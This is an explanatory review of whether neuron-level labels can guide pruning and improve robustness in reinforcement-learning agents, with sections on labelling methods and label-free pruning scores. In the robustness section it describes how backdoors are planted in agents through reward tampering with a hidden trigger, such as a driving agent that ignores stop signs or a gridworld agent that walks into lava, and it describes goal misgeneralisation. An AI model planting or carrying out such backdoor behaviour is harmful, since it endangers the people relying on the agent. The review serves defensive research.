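# Using neuron-level interpretations to guide pruning and improve robustness in reinforcement-learning agents

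## What would it mean to prune or harden an agent by reading its neurons?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated robot. Most modern agents choose their actions with a neural network, and even a small network contains thousands of learned numbers. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers do. Some describe each neuron individually, using a short phrase or logical formula to specify the situations in which it becomes active.

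Accurate descriptions of an agent's neurons might help an engineer delete the ones it does not need, so that the network is smaller and takes less compute to run, or remove or edit the ones that make it fragile. Hardly anyone has tried this on agents, so much of the relevant evidence comes from related work on pruning, attacks and repair.

### How an agent acts through a network

At each step the agent receives a state $s$, a description of its situation. Lunar Lander is a standard test environment in which the agent must land a small spacecraft. Its state is eight numbers: two for position, two for velocity, the angle, the turning rate, and two yes-or-no readings for whether each leg touches the ground. The agent picks an action $a$, such as firing the left engine. The environment then returns a reward and the next state.

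The rule that takes states to actions is the policy, written $\pi(a|s)$: the probability of choosing $a$ in state $s$. Training looks for a policy with a high return, meaning the total reward over a run. Researchers usually count later rewards for a little less, using a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$\eta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

A value function gives the return an agent can expect, either starting from a state, $V(s)$, or after taking a particular first action in that state, $Q(s,a)$. A policy network computes the policy, and a value network estimates a value function.

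Two training methods recur throughout this literature, and Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025) also single them out in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates $Q(s,a)$ for each available action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains the policy network directly and limits how far each update can move it. PPO also trains a value estimate to aid learning, but after training only the policy output determines the agent's actions.

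### Neurons, ablation and pruning

Between a network's input and its output lie hidden layers, and each hidden layer is a row of neurons, or units. In the most common design, neuron $j$ multiplies the numbers $x_i$ from the layer before by its incoming weights, adds a constant called the bias, and replaces any negative result with zero:

$$h_j = \max\Big(0, \sum_i w_{ji}x_i + b_j\Big)$$

The result $h_j$ is the neuron's activation for that input. In networks that process images, the comparable unit is a channel, the grid of activations that one filter produces as it slides across the image.

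A concept label is a human-readable condition on the agent's state, assigned to a neuron to describe when it is active. Jiang, Huang and Zuo (2025), in *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Explanations for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found a neuron in a Lunar Lander agent that is active almost exactly when both legs touch the ground. They measured the fit by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of states where the neuron is active and the label holds, divided by the number where at least one of these is true. The similarity for this neuron was 0.984, where 1 is a perfect match.

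A good fit shows when a neuron is active, but not what the agent would do without it. The usual way to find that out is ablation, which means fixing the neuron's activation at zero, or at its average, and running the agent again. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a PPO agent that plays the video game Pong at expert level with only three active neurons in one of its layers. One of them, neuron 54, carries almost no information about which way the agent moves. It scores 0.014 on a measure of how well a neuron separates the actions, while the other two score 0.72 and 0.80. Yet ablating neuron 54 cuts the game score from +19.4 to +7.4.

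The paper's explanation is that neuron 54 tracks value, since the policy and value outputs share this layer and the neuron's activation correlates with the value estimate at 0.516. This seems incomplete because the value output doesn't affect the agent's moves during play. Neuron 54 must also affect the policy output, presumably in combination with the other two neurons, and testing one neuron at a time would miss that combined effect.

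Pruning makes the removal permanent. Neuron $j$ affects the rest of the network only through its outgoing weights $v_{kj}$, because neuron $k$ in the next layer receives $\sum_j v_{kj}h_j + c_k$, with $c_k$ its own bias. To delete neuron $j$ is therefore to set

$$w_{ji}=0 \text{ for all } i, \qquad b_j=0, \qquad v_{kj}=0 \text{ for all } k.$$

Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, write out the same three assignments for a unit in an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. The first two force the activation to zero and the third cuts the outgoing connection, so the engineer can remove the neuron from the stored network. Pruning a neuron has the same effect on everything downstream as ablating it to zero, so ablation is an easy way to test pruning beforehand. Ablating to the average differs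 only by a constant, $v_{kj}\bar{h}_j$, which the engineer can fold into $c_k$. Pruning and ablation are no longer equivalent if the engineer trains the network further after the cut, since the remaining neurons can then take over what the pruned neuron did.

Fraser and Wielopolski's experiment also shows that a correct label can mislead someone deciding what to prune. They trained autoencoders that reproduce colours so that one chosen unit would stand for red. Deleting that unit destroyed red, as intended, but in one design it destroyed cyan just as thoroughly, because nothing in training had kept other colours out of the unit. The deletion removed red alone only after they added a penalty, absent from ordinary agent training, that pushed everything else away from the unit.

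Engineers can prune individual weights (unstructured pruning) or whole neurons and channels (structured pruning), and sparsity is the share they remove. They choose what to remove first using a score called the pruning criterion. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues, 2025) lists random choice, weight size and saliency, an estimate of how much the output depends on a weight, among the common criteria. Another criterion is activity, which makes dormant neurons, whose average activation is very small relative to the rest of their layer, obvious candidates. All of these are heuristics that don't require any account of what a neuron encodes. Relevance scores fall between such heuristics and interpretation. Methods such as layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) trace an output back through the network and give each unit a share of it, which measures how much the unit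 contributed without describing what it responds to.

### Robust to what?

"Hardening" an agent can mean at least three things, and success at one of them promises little about the others.

An adversary may alter what the agent observes without changing the environment. The standard model of this attack comes from *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020). The adversary replaces the true state $s$ with an altered one, $\nu(s)$. The agent acts on $\nu(s)$, but the environment moves on from $s$. Pedley and colleagues keep the altered state within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the true one, as if someone could falsify each sensor reading by a small amount. The clean return is the total reward on undisturbed observations, and the attacked return is the total under attack. A robustness certificate is a proved upper bound on how much an attack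 of limited size can reduce the return. The returns matter as well as the gap between them, because a policy network with every weight at zero ignores its input and is useless, even though false readings can't hurt it.

A backdoor is a different problem because the fault is in the network before anyone attacks. During training, somebody teaches the agent to misbehave whenever a particular trigger appears. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024) gives the example of a malicious insider who adjusts a driving agent's rewards so that it disregards stop signs when a certain sticker is nearby. Triggers can be much less conspicuous. In one of the paper's experiments, the agent has to cross a grid while avoiding lava, but it walks into the lava when a few lava squares form a cross. On 1,000 episodes without the trigger, this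 agent and a clean one both succeeded about 95% of the time, so both would have passed ordinary testing.

An agent can also fail without an adversary, when it meets situations unlike those in training. It may become incompetent, or it may competently pursue an unintended goal, which Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) call goal misgeneralisation. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully but ran past the coin to the end. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

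A single repair seems unlikely to fix all of these. Making a network less sensitive to small changes in its input should help against falsified sensor readings. But the CoinRun agent has no trouble with small changes, so this repair presumably wouldn't stop it from running past the coin.

### Where the proposal comes from

The idea of connecting neuron labels with pruning is older than its application to agents. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) used logical formulas to describe single neurons in an image classifier and in a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. They left open whether pruning tends to remove the "lower quality" neurons that their method picks out. In the image classifier, the better a formula fitted a neuron, the more accurate the model was on inputs that activated it (a correlation of 0.31). In the language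 model the correlation was negative (−0.60), because neurons with well-fitting formulas had often learned shallow tricks, such as treating the word "nobody" as a sign of contradiction. Pruning the language model by keeping the neurons that were easiest to explain would therefore have preserved many that relied on such tricks.

Jiang and colleagues extended the formula method to agents in February 2025. Their agents are small, with hidden layers of 64 neurons, and play Lunar Lander and blackjack. The original version of the paper ended by listing network pruning and better robustness as future applications of the labels, but tested neither. The revised version drops both and lists visual inputs and formal safety verification as future work instead.

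The revised version tests whether changing the state changes the agent's behaviour. In one case, it moves the lander from the right of the landing pad to the left. A neuron whose label mostly amounts to "right of the pad" switched off, and the agent went from firing its left engine to firing its main engine. The paper presents this as causal confirmation of the label. But moving the lander changes the input to every neuron that depends on horizontal position, and any of them could have caused the agent to change engines. Showing that this neuron was responsible would require holding the state fixed and ablating the neuron.

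The proposal first appeared in the literature as a closing remark, which was removed in revision. The broader hope behind it is common. Cheng and colleagues, in their survey from the same month, also want tools that look inside the network to support "targeted policy debugging". *Engineering Resource-constrained Software Systems with DNN Components* (2026) has since carried out the pruning half of the idea for image classifiers. Its framework finds the neurons responsible for given concepts and prunes accordingly, for instance so that a security camera's model recognises people but not animals or vehicles. It is less clear which abilities a lander could lose, since it needs to handle both the descent and the touchdown.

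### Three claims that can come apart

This question concerns networks that act in an environment. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on the insides of neural networks, notes that researchers developed and evaluated the field's methods predominantly on language models. Results from language models and classifiers can stand in where nobody has run the experiment on an agent, but they are weaker evidence, so it matters which kind of network produced each result. An agent's error changes the state it faces next, so small errors can build up over a long run, whereas a classifier's error on one image doesn't affect the next.

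Even for agents alone, the proposal to use neuron labels to prune and harden them combines several claims, and evidence for one can easily be mistaken for evidence for another.

The most basic requirement is that someone who reads a neuron's label before any ablation can predict whether removing the neuron will hurt the agent's performance. In the Pong agent, a reader who knew only that neuron 54 does not distinguish up from down might well have removed it by mistake.

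A stronger claim is that labels predict the effect of removing a neuron better than ordinary heuristics do. Labels could be informative and still add nothing to a count of how often each neuron fires. Jiang and colleagues labelled only neurons that were active in at least 5% of the states they sampled, so the least active ones, which an activity heuristic would remove first, have no labels. They also found that wider networks solved Lunar Lander equally well but matched the labels less closely. This is a problem for label-guided pruning, because wide networks with spare neurons are the ones most worth pruning. In a network as small as theirs, with 192 hidden neurons, one could also ablate each neuron in turn instead of using labels. Labels would be more useful for choosing groups of neurons to remove together, because there are soon too many combinations to test them all.

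The last claim is that any gain in robustness comes from the interpretation and not from the removal itself. Removal alone can improve robustness. Pedley and colleagues proved, for one kind of certificate, that deleting weights from a fixed policy network never loosens the bound, no matter which weights are deleted. Pruning can also weaken backdoors in classifiers. In *Fine-Pruning* (2018), the defender feeds clean inputs to a suspect network and deletes neurons, starting with the least active. The backdoor's success rate fell from 99% to 0% in a face recogniser and from 98% to 35% in a traffic-sign recogniser, and the defender didn't need to know what any of the deleted neurons encoded. A gain in robustness after label-guided pruning is therefore evidence for the labels only if removing the same number of neurons without using the labels produces a smaller gain.

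## How can one find out what a neuron in an agent encodes?

Pruning neurons based on what they encode requires labeling them first. The usual method is to run the agent, record every neuron's activation in thousands of states, and search for a condition on the state that is true when the neuron is active and false otherwise.

Bau and colleagues introduced this approach for image classifiers in 2017 as Network Dissection. They used pictures in which people had outlined every patch of sky, water, car and so on. They counted a unit as active wherever its activation was in the top 0.5% of its values, and labeled it with the single concept whose outlines best overlapped those places. Mu and Andreas then allowed logical formulas in place of single concepts. They found that one unit, labeled "bullring" by Network Dissection, responds to sports fields other than football fields. The longer description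 raised the unit's overlap score from 0.05 to 0.17.

For an agent like the one in Lunar Lander, nobody has to outline anything, because a computer can check a condition such as "the left leg touches the ground" directly from the eight numbers of the state. The difficulty is deciding which conditions to allow.

### From activations to a formula

In the original version of their paper, Jiang, Huang and Zuo (2025), in *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, chose the conditions by hand. They split the lander's horizontal position into six bands and its height into seven, with further bands for speed, tilt and turning rate. The revised version finds the boundaries automatically, by looking for cut points that separate states with a high estimated return from states with a low one. Suppose $K$ cut points on one variable, such as height, divide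 the sampled states $S$ into bands $S_0, \dots, S_K$. The best cut points are those that most reduce the variance of the value function $V$ within the bands:

$$\Delta = \operatorname{Var}_{s \in S}[V(s)] - \sum_{k=0}^{K} \frac{|S_k|}{|S|}\,\operatorname{Var}_{s \in S_k}[V(s)]$$

For example, if four states in order of height have values 10, 12, 50 and 52, their variance is 401. A cut in the middle leaves a variance of 1 in each band, a reduction of 400. A cut after the first state reduces the variance by only 147.

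The revised version uses four cut points per variable, but its list of thresholds starts the highest band of Y at 1.37, while its text starts it at 0.91. Each band becomes a basic condition, and the two leg sensors supply two more. Every label therefore depends on the value estimate. If a neuron switches on at a height where the expected return hardly changes, there will be no boundary there, so its label will fit poorly even if the neuron is simple.

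The method then counts a neuron as active in a state if its value is above zero, no matter how far above, and inactive otherwise. Jiang and colleagues applied this cutoff, and their 5% minimum for labelling a neuron, to a sample of 10,000 states. Mu and Andreas had used almost the same settings for their language model, with 10,000 examples, a cutoff at zero and a 5% minimum.

Each candidate label then gets a score $J$, its Jaccard similarity to the neuron's signal. Labels that are too narrow or too broad score lower. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a hypothetical neuron that responds to pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "pet" scores 1, "dog" 0.67 and "animal" 0.5.

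The last step is to find the formula with the highest score. Formulas can join up to five basic conditions with AND, OR and NOT, so about thirty basic conditions give more than a billion formulas. Beam search avoids scoring them all. It scores the short formulas, keeps the best ten, builds longer formulas from those, and repeats until it reaches the maximum length. In each round, Mu and Andreas add new basic conditions to the ten kept formulas. In the pseudocode of Jiang and colleagues' original version, the kept formulas combine only with one another, so a condition that drops out after the first round cannot be used later.

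Beam search can therefore miss the best formula. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) presents an algorithm that provably finds it, and compares the two methods on three image classifiers. Where concepts overlapped, beam search missed the best formula for 9% of units in one network, 23% in another and 39% in the third. The loss in score was small. In the first network, the affected units averaged 0.073 with beam search and 0.077 with the best formula.

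The loss in meaning can be larger. Beam search labelled one unit "(ball pit or flower) and not dining room", which suggests that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms. The dataset contains none, so nothing supports that part of the label. The formula "(flower and not dining room) or ball pit" has the same score and does not exclude ball pits in dining rooms, but beam search could not reach it because it had already joined "ball pit" to "flower".

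An agent's conditions overlap heavily because every lander state falls into one band of each variable, so similar errors seem likely. La Rosa and Gilpin's algorithm also slows down when almost no input satisfies only one condition, as is the case here. But a computer could probably test every one of a billion formulas on 10,000 states.

### The labels

The main agents are deep Q-networks with three hidden layers, and the original version labels neurons in the second. It also applies the method to a PPO agent that flies a lander with continuous engine control, and reports similar labels.

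The Blackjack state consists of the player's total, the dealer's visible card, and whether the player holds an ace that can count as 11. Several neurons correspond to recognisable pieces of strategy.

| Blackjack neuron | Label | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | The player's total is 17 to 21 | 0.92 |
| 17 | The dealer shows 7 to 10 | 0.89 |
| 6 | The player's total is not 9, 10 or 11 | 0.89 |
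| 13 | The player's total is 6 to 10 | 0.79 |
| 60 | The total is 20 or 21 without a usable ace, against a dealer's ten | 0.60 |

Neurons 28 and 17 track things a good player needs to know, since a player with 17 or more should usually stop taking cards and a strong dealer's card is a reason to take more risk. The original version also lists how strongly each neuron pushes towards "stick" and "hit", which describes its effects, not its label.

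In Lunar Lander, neurons 19 and 41 have the two highest scores, 0.984 and 0.999, but their labels differ between the two versions of the paper. The label for neuron 19 changes from either leg touching the ground in the original version to both legs touching it in the revised one. In the original version, neuron 41 is active when the lander is nearly upright and its left leg is off the ground, but the revised version gives it a different formula. The network seems to be the same, because both versions report activations of 4.00 and −4.48 for neuron 5 in the same experiment. If so, the set of conditions and the search changed, and a neuron's label depends on both.

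The labels "either leg" and "both legs" can score almost equally well because a lander rarely stands on one leg for long. Suppose both legs are down in 2,000 of the sampled states and exactly one leg is down in 30. The labels' Jaccard similarity is then 2,000/2,030, or 0.985. But those 30 states are the moments of touchdown, when a mistake could tip the lander over. Because the Jaccard score counts every state equally, it barely separates the two labels, even though the difference between them matters to an engineer.

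Labels may fit individual neurons less well in wider networks because these networks spread a concept over more neurons. Mu and Andreas point out that describing neurons one at a time cannot reveal concepts that several neurons share.

### A high score can come cheaply

Suppose a neuron is active in 9,900 of 10,000 states. Suppose its label is also true in 9,900 states, but the 100 exceptions are completely different ones. The neuron is active and the label true in 9,800 states, and at least one of these holds in all 10,000, so

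$$J = \frac{9{,}800}{10{,}000} = 0.98.$$

This score is excellent, even though the label is wrong about every state in which the neuron is off. A label that was no better at predicting a rarely active neuron would score almost 0. If the neuron and the label were each on in 100 states, with no states in common, the score would be 0.

The label "always", which is true in every state, scores exactly the share of states in which the neuron is active, so a useful label has to score higher than that. A score of 0.999 for neuron 41 would be remarkable if the neuron were active in a third of the states, but worthless if it were active in 99.9% of them. The 5% filter doesn't rule out the second case, because it only removes neurons that are almost never active.

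Neuron 6 in the Blackjack agent seems to be a real example. Its label is true unless the player's total is 9, 10 or 11. With two cards from an endless deck, those totals come up in 21 of 169 deals, so the label is true about 88% of the time. To find the highest possible Jaccard score, take the share of states where the label is true and the share where the neuron is active, and divide the smaller by the larger. The label's score of 0.89 therefore requires the neuron to be active in at least 78% of states, if the sampled hands resemble opening hands. The label "always" would then score at least 0.78, which is at most 0.11 lower. The search can build a formula that is always true, such as "has a usable ace or has no usable ace", so a Blackjack neuron that is active in 95% of states could score 0.95 whatever it encodes.

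Mu and Andreas had the same problem with their language model. One unit scored 0.586 with a label that amounts to "the first sentence contains a noun, and the second doesn't contain 'sleeping', 'alone' or 'nobody'". That label must fit a large share of sentence pairs, and they marked the unit "unclear". A unit they could interpret, which responds when the two sentences share most of their words, scored only 0.118.

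The clearest evidence comes from *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, in which La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) divided each unit's activations in an image classifier into five ranges, from weakest to strongest, and searched for a label for each. Average scores were highest for the weakest range (0.27) and lowest for the strongest (0.09), yet 93% of the labels for the weakest range were vague, such as "black or blue or grey". The search produced the same kind of label for untrained networks, where a label can't describe anything the network learned. An engineer could run this control on the lander with little effort by labelling an untrained copy of its network and checking how high the labels score.

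La Rosa and colleagues also warn that longer formulas raise the score artificially. In Mu and Andreas's image classifier, the average score rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with ten. Some of that gain is real, as with the sports fields, but a longer formula also has more chances to fit by accident. Scores for formulas of different lengths are therefore hard to compare.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores for how well a label fits a neuron. They took labels that fitted well, randomly removed half of the positive cases or added enough to double them, and checked whether the score fell. Only five scores, including Jaccard similarity, passed both tests. The second test doesn't cover neurons that are nearly always active, because the positive cases can't be doubled when a concept is already true for more than half of the inputs.

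Pearson correlation also passed, and it did better than Jaccard similarity in a further comparison on units whose true concept was known. It scored 0.877 against Jaccard's 0.814, on a scale where 1 means that every correct label outscored every incorrect one. According to Oikarinen and colleagues, this is probably because turning activations into yes or no discards information. Correlation would also have exposed the misleading label in the example above, which scored 0.98, because its correlation with the neuron is about −0.01. When a neuron never switches off, only the size of its activation varies, and a cutoff at zero discards that variation.

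They also recommend scoring a label on data that was not used to find it. Jiang and colleagues' original algorithm reports the winning formula's score on the same states it used to find that formula. The new states should come from different landings. Splitting the existing states at random would help little, because neighbouring states in one landing are nearly identical.

### Changing the state to test a label

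Besides scoring labels, Jiang and colleagues altered states so that a label no longer held. In their lander experiment, they changed the horizontal position from 0.27 to −0.24, and neuron 5's value fell from 4.00 to −4.48, as its label implied. The negative figure is presumably the value before the network replaces negatives with zero. This is a fair test of whether the label describes when the neuron is active, though each test covers only one new state.

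The experiment could not distinguish two descriptions of neuron 5, because both imply that the neuron should be off at the tested position, −0.24. In the original version, the main part of the neuron's label requires the lander to be outside the band from −0.25 to 0. The revised version describes the neuron, roughly, as responding to being right of the pad. If the lander had been moved slightly further left, to −0.30, with nothing else changed, the original label would have become true again and the neuron should have been active. Under the revised description, it should have stayed off.

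The Blackjack tests have the same form:

- Lowering the player's total from 20 to 14 took neuron 28 from 2.04 to −1.03, and the agent switched from "stick" to "hit".
- Raising the total from 6 to 17 took neuron 13 from 2.04 to −6.89, and the agent switched from "hit" to "stick".
- With a total of 15, changing the dealer's card from 9 to 5 took neuron 17 from 1.07 to −0.92, and the agent switched from "hit" to "stick".

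All three neurons behaved as their labels implied. The changes of action are much weaker evidence, because any competent Blackjack player would make them, whatever its neurons were like. In the second test, raising the total to 17 makes neuron 13's label false, but it also makes neuron 28's label true. Either neuron could have caused the agent to stick, and so could any of the unlabeled neurons. As with the lander, only ablation could show which one did.

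Jiang and colleagues did not ablate any neurons, so their tests support the labels as descriptions of what the neurons respond to but do not show how the neurons affect the agent's behavior. The original version of their paper nevertheless concludes that the labels "genuinely capture the network's decision-making logic". Mu and Andreas had been more careful, warning readers not to rely too heavily on their own labels as causal proof.

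### Fitting a decision tree to each neuron

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, avoided some of these problems by fitting a decision tree to each neuron. The tree predicts the neuron's activation from the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions about the state, such as whether a pendulum's angle is below −0.34. Each series of answers, which they call a decision path, forms a description such as "the angle is below −0.34 and the pendulum is turning faster than 1.73".

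Each tree's thresholds are fitted to its own neuron, so the tree can describe a neuron well even if the neuron switches at a point where the expected return hardly changes. The tree also predicts the size of the activation, so it doesn't need a cutoff at zero. If the state variables don't help predict the activation, the tree doesn't branch and the neuron gets no description, whereas Jaccard scoring could have given the same neuron a broad label with a high score.

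The trees use at most three questions, and every path must cover at least 10% of the data. A neuron that matters only in a rare emergency would be hard to describe with such a tree, and it might also fall below Jiang and colleagues' 5% filter. This matters for pruning because a rarely active neuron could still prevent a crash.

Wang and colleagues interpreted neurons in three very small networks: four in a controller that balances a pendulum, ten in one that makes a simulated two-legged robot run, and eight in one that steers a car from camera images. The first two learned through PPO, and the third learned from recorded driving. In the running robot, one neuron rose and fell with the gait. Another responded most strongly when the robot was about to stumble or flip forward. When its activation indicated that a foot had touched down too early, the reward at the next step averaged 5.4, compared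 with 6.2 otherwise. The description therefore matched states that were bad for the robot, though this doesn't show that the neuron helped it recover.

They also measured disentanglement, which is the extent to which each neuron corresponds to one behaviour and each behaviour to one neuron. Since nobody knows an agent's true behaviours in advance, they used the decision paths as stand-ins. The measure that best tracked how short and simple the descriptions were is the mutual information gap. For path number $k$, the entropy $H_k$ is the initial uncertainty about whether the agent is on that path. The mutual information between a neuron and the path is how much of this uncertainty disappears once one knows the neuron's activation. If $a_k$ is the highest mutual information that any neuron has with the path, $b_k$ is the second highest, and there are $K$ paths in all, the gap is

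$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{a_k - b_k}{H_k}.$$

The full version also corrects for paths that naturally go together, such as moving forward quickly and moving forward slowly. A gap near 1 means a single neuron carries nearly all the information about each behaviour. A gap near 0 means that at least two neurons carry about the same amount or that none carries much.

An ordinary fully connected network had a gap of 0.18 on the running robot and 0.14 on the driving task. Neural circuit policies, which are deliberately sparse networks, had gaps of 0.22 and 0.39. So, at least on these tasks, the best neuron has only a small advantage over the next best in the kind of network that Jiang and colleagues labelled.

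The gap is useful for pruning because it gives some warning that two neurons carry the same information, which their labels would not show. Removing one of them may do little harm because the other can stand in for it. But the gap measures what an observer could work out from a neuron, and the rest of the network may not use that information at all.

Inferring the situation from a neuron's activation was unreliable even in these small networks. When Wang and colleagues used a neuron's activation to infer which conditions held in the running robot, only 53% of the inferred conditions were true with the fully connected network and 59% with the neural circuit policy.

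They also asked ten people to predict which way the car would steer, given the camera image and the rules extracted from the neurons. People were right 60% of the time with rules from the other networks and 65% with rules from the neural circuit policy. Guessing between the two options would give 50%. No comparison group saw only the image, so it is unclear how much of the small improvement over guessing came from the rules.

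## Which neurons can be removed without interpreting any of them?

Labelling an agent's neurons takes thousands of recorded states and a long search through possible formulas. Engineers prune networks without labels, using scores that take seconds to compute. Labelling is worthwhile only if it leads to better pruning choices than these scores do.

### Four scores that need no labels

The most common score is weight magnitude. To prune individual weights, an engineer removes the ones closest to zero. To prune whole neurons, the engineer combines each neuron's weights into one number, such as

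$$m_j = \sqrt{\sum_i w_{ji}^2},$$

and removes the neurons with the lowest values. Pedley and colleagues offer a reason why this works. In their upper bound on an agent's losses, the cost of pruning is proportional to $\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert$, the overall size of the change in the weights. Setting a weight to zero changes it by exactly its own size, so removing the smallest weights keeps the total change as small as possible. But the bound uses a single sensitivity figure for the whole network, and in practice a small weight can matter a great deal if it multiplies a large activation.

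Activity is the neuron's average absolute activation over a sample of states, $a_j = \mathbb{E}_s[|h_j(s)|]$. A neuron that is nearly always at zero passes almost nothing to the next layer. This score ignores the outgoing weights, which can give a small activation a large effect.

Gradient saliency estimates the effect of the removal itself. Let $L$ be a number computed from the network's output, such as the training loss or the value estimate for one action. The gradient $\partial L/\partial h_j$ is the rate at which $L$ changes as neuron $j$'s activation changes. Taking the activation from $h_j$ down to zero should therefore change $L$ by about $-h_j\,\partial L/\partial h_j$, which gives the score

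$$g_j = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\,\left|h_j(s)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_j(s)}\right|\,\right].$$

For a single weight, the equivalent is $|w\,\partial L/\partial w|$. This first-order estimate assumes the loss changes linearly as the weight goes to zero, so it can be badly wrong when removing the weight changes the network a lot. With agents, an engineer usually can't compute gradients through the environment, so $L$ describes the agent's current decision rather than its return over the rest of the run.

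These scores can disagree. Suppose neuron A has an average activation of 50 and an outgoing weight of 0.1, while neuron B has an average activation of 0.5 and an outgoing weight of 2. A adds 5 to the next layer and B adds 1. An engineer going by outgoing weights would remove A first, but one going by activity or saliency would remove B first. Magnitude and activity also depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten does not change the agent's behaviour, but it makes both $m_j$ and $a_j$ ten times larger while saliency stays the same.

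All three scores can also overrate a neuron that outputs the same high value in every state. An engineer could delete it and add its constant contribution to the next layer's biases without changing the agent's behavior.

The remaining option is to choose neurons at random, which serves as a control for the others. Even then, the engineer must decide how much to remove from each layer. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a rule that keeps a larger share of the weights in small layers. Between layers of $n$ and $m$ neurons, the share kept is proportional to $(n+m)/(nm)$. In a network with 8 inputs and hidden layers of 64 neurons, the input layer would keep 4.5 times as large a share of its weights as the next layer.

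### Neurons that have gone silent

Activity is a natural score for agents because their networks accumulate neurons that hardly ever activate. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compare each neuron's average activation with the average for its layer of $H$ neurons:

$$s_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_s\left[|h_i(s)|\right]}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_s\left[|h_k(s)|\right]}.$$

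They call a neuron dormant if its score is no higher than a threshold $\tau$. For example, if four neurons have average activations of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the layer's average is 2 and the scores are 2, 1.5, 0.5 and 0. With $\tau = 0$, only the last neuron is dormant. With $\tau = 0.1$, any neuron with up to a tenth of the layer's average activation would count as dormant.

In DQN agents playing Atari games, the share of dormant neurons rose steadily during training. It also rose in agents trained on simulated robot tasks in MuJoCo with soft actor-critic (SAC), a method that trains a policy network alongside value networks. Sokar and colleagues traced the problem mainly to moving targets, since an agent learns from its own changing estimates of future reward. In an image classifier with fixed labels, the number of dormant neurons fell during training, but it jumped whenever the experimenters shuffled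 the labels. Agents that learned from a fixed set of recorded games still accumulated dormant neurons, unless the experimenters also fixed the targets.

Neurons that went dormant tended to stay dormant. Sokar and colleagues pruned every neuron that went dormant while a DQN agent was training, and the agent's performance did not get worse. They then pruned dormant neurons from SAC agents every 200,000 steps during million-step training runs and again found no effect on performance.

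Both tests used a threshold of zero, so the pruned neurons had produced no output in any of the states the researchers checked, and removing them couldn't change what the network did in those states. The tests do show that these neurons would not have become useful later in training, but they don't show that an engineer can safely remove neurons with low but nonzero activity.

Even a score of zero can be misleading, because the SAC agents' scores came from a sample of 256 states. A neuron that is active in one state in a thousand would be inactive in every state of about 77% of such samples. If that neuron prevents a rare crash, removing it might barely lower the average return.

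A different experiment in the same paper is a better test of activity as a criterion. Sokar and colleagues treat dormancy by recycling neurons, which means giving them new random incoming weights and setting their outgoing weights to zero. At that moment, recycling has the same effect on the network's output as pruning. Every 1,000 steps, they recycled a preset share of the neurons, starting at 10% and shrinking to zero, and chose the least active neurons, the most active ones or a random selection. Performance collapsed when they recycled random neurons or the most active ones. Activity therefore helps identify neurons that a DQN agent can spare, at least during training. A more elaborate score of each neuron's usefulness did about as well as activity alone.

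In some agents, removing dormant neurons has even improved performance. In *Neuroplastic Expansion in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2024) start with a network at about a quarter of its full size and add connections during training where the gradients are largest. They also prune neurons with zero activation. On Walker Walk, a task in which a simulated robot learns to walk from camera images, the average return was 491 with this pruning and 368 without it. On a task where the agent swings up a pole, it was 425 with pruning and 382 without.

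The pruned neurons were silent, so removing them can't have immediately improved the agent's behavior, and the benefit must have come during later training. Liu and colleagues give pruned neurons fresh random weights and let them rejoin the network later, so pruning makes room for new connections. An agent that has finished training would gain nothing from this.

### Pruning while the agent is still learning

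The largest reductions come from pruning weights gradually during training. Obando-Ceron, Courville and Castro (2024), in *In value-based deep reinforcement learning, a pruned network is a good network*, applied this method, called gradual magnitude pruning, to Atari agents. They left the network whole for the first 20% of training, removed the smallest weights in stages until the 80% mark, and trained what remained for the rest of the run. Between the start of pruning, $t_0$, and its end, $t_1$, the sparsity at step $t$ is

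$$s_t = s_F\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{t - t_0}{t_1 - t_0}\right)^3\right),$$

where $s_F$ is the final sparsity, usually 95%. The cube makes pruning fast at first, when there are plenty of small weights, and slow towards the end. Halfway through the pruning period, sparsity has already reached 83%.

Scores rose by close to 60% for DQN and 50% for Rainbow, an extended version of DQN, when the researchers widened the networks and then pruned them. The comparison was with networks of the normal width and no pruning. Without pruning, widening the networks made the scores worse. The gains also depended on the type of network and the training method:

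- DQN improved little with its original, smaller image-processing network.
- SAC improved on two of five robot tasks.
- PPO showed no real change.
- Agents limited to 100,000 steps of experience did not improve.

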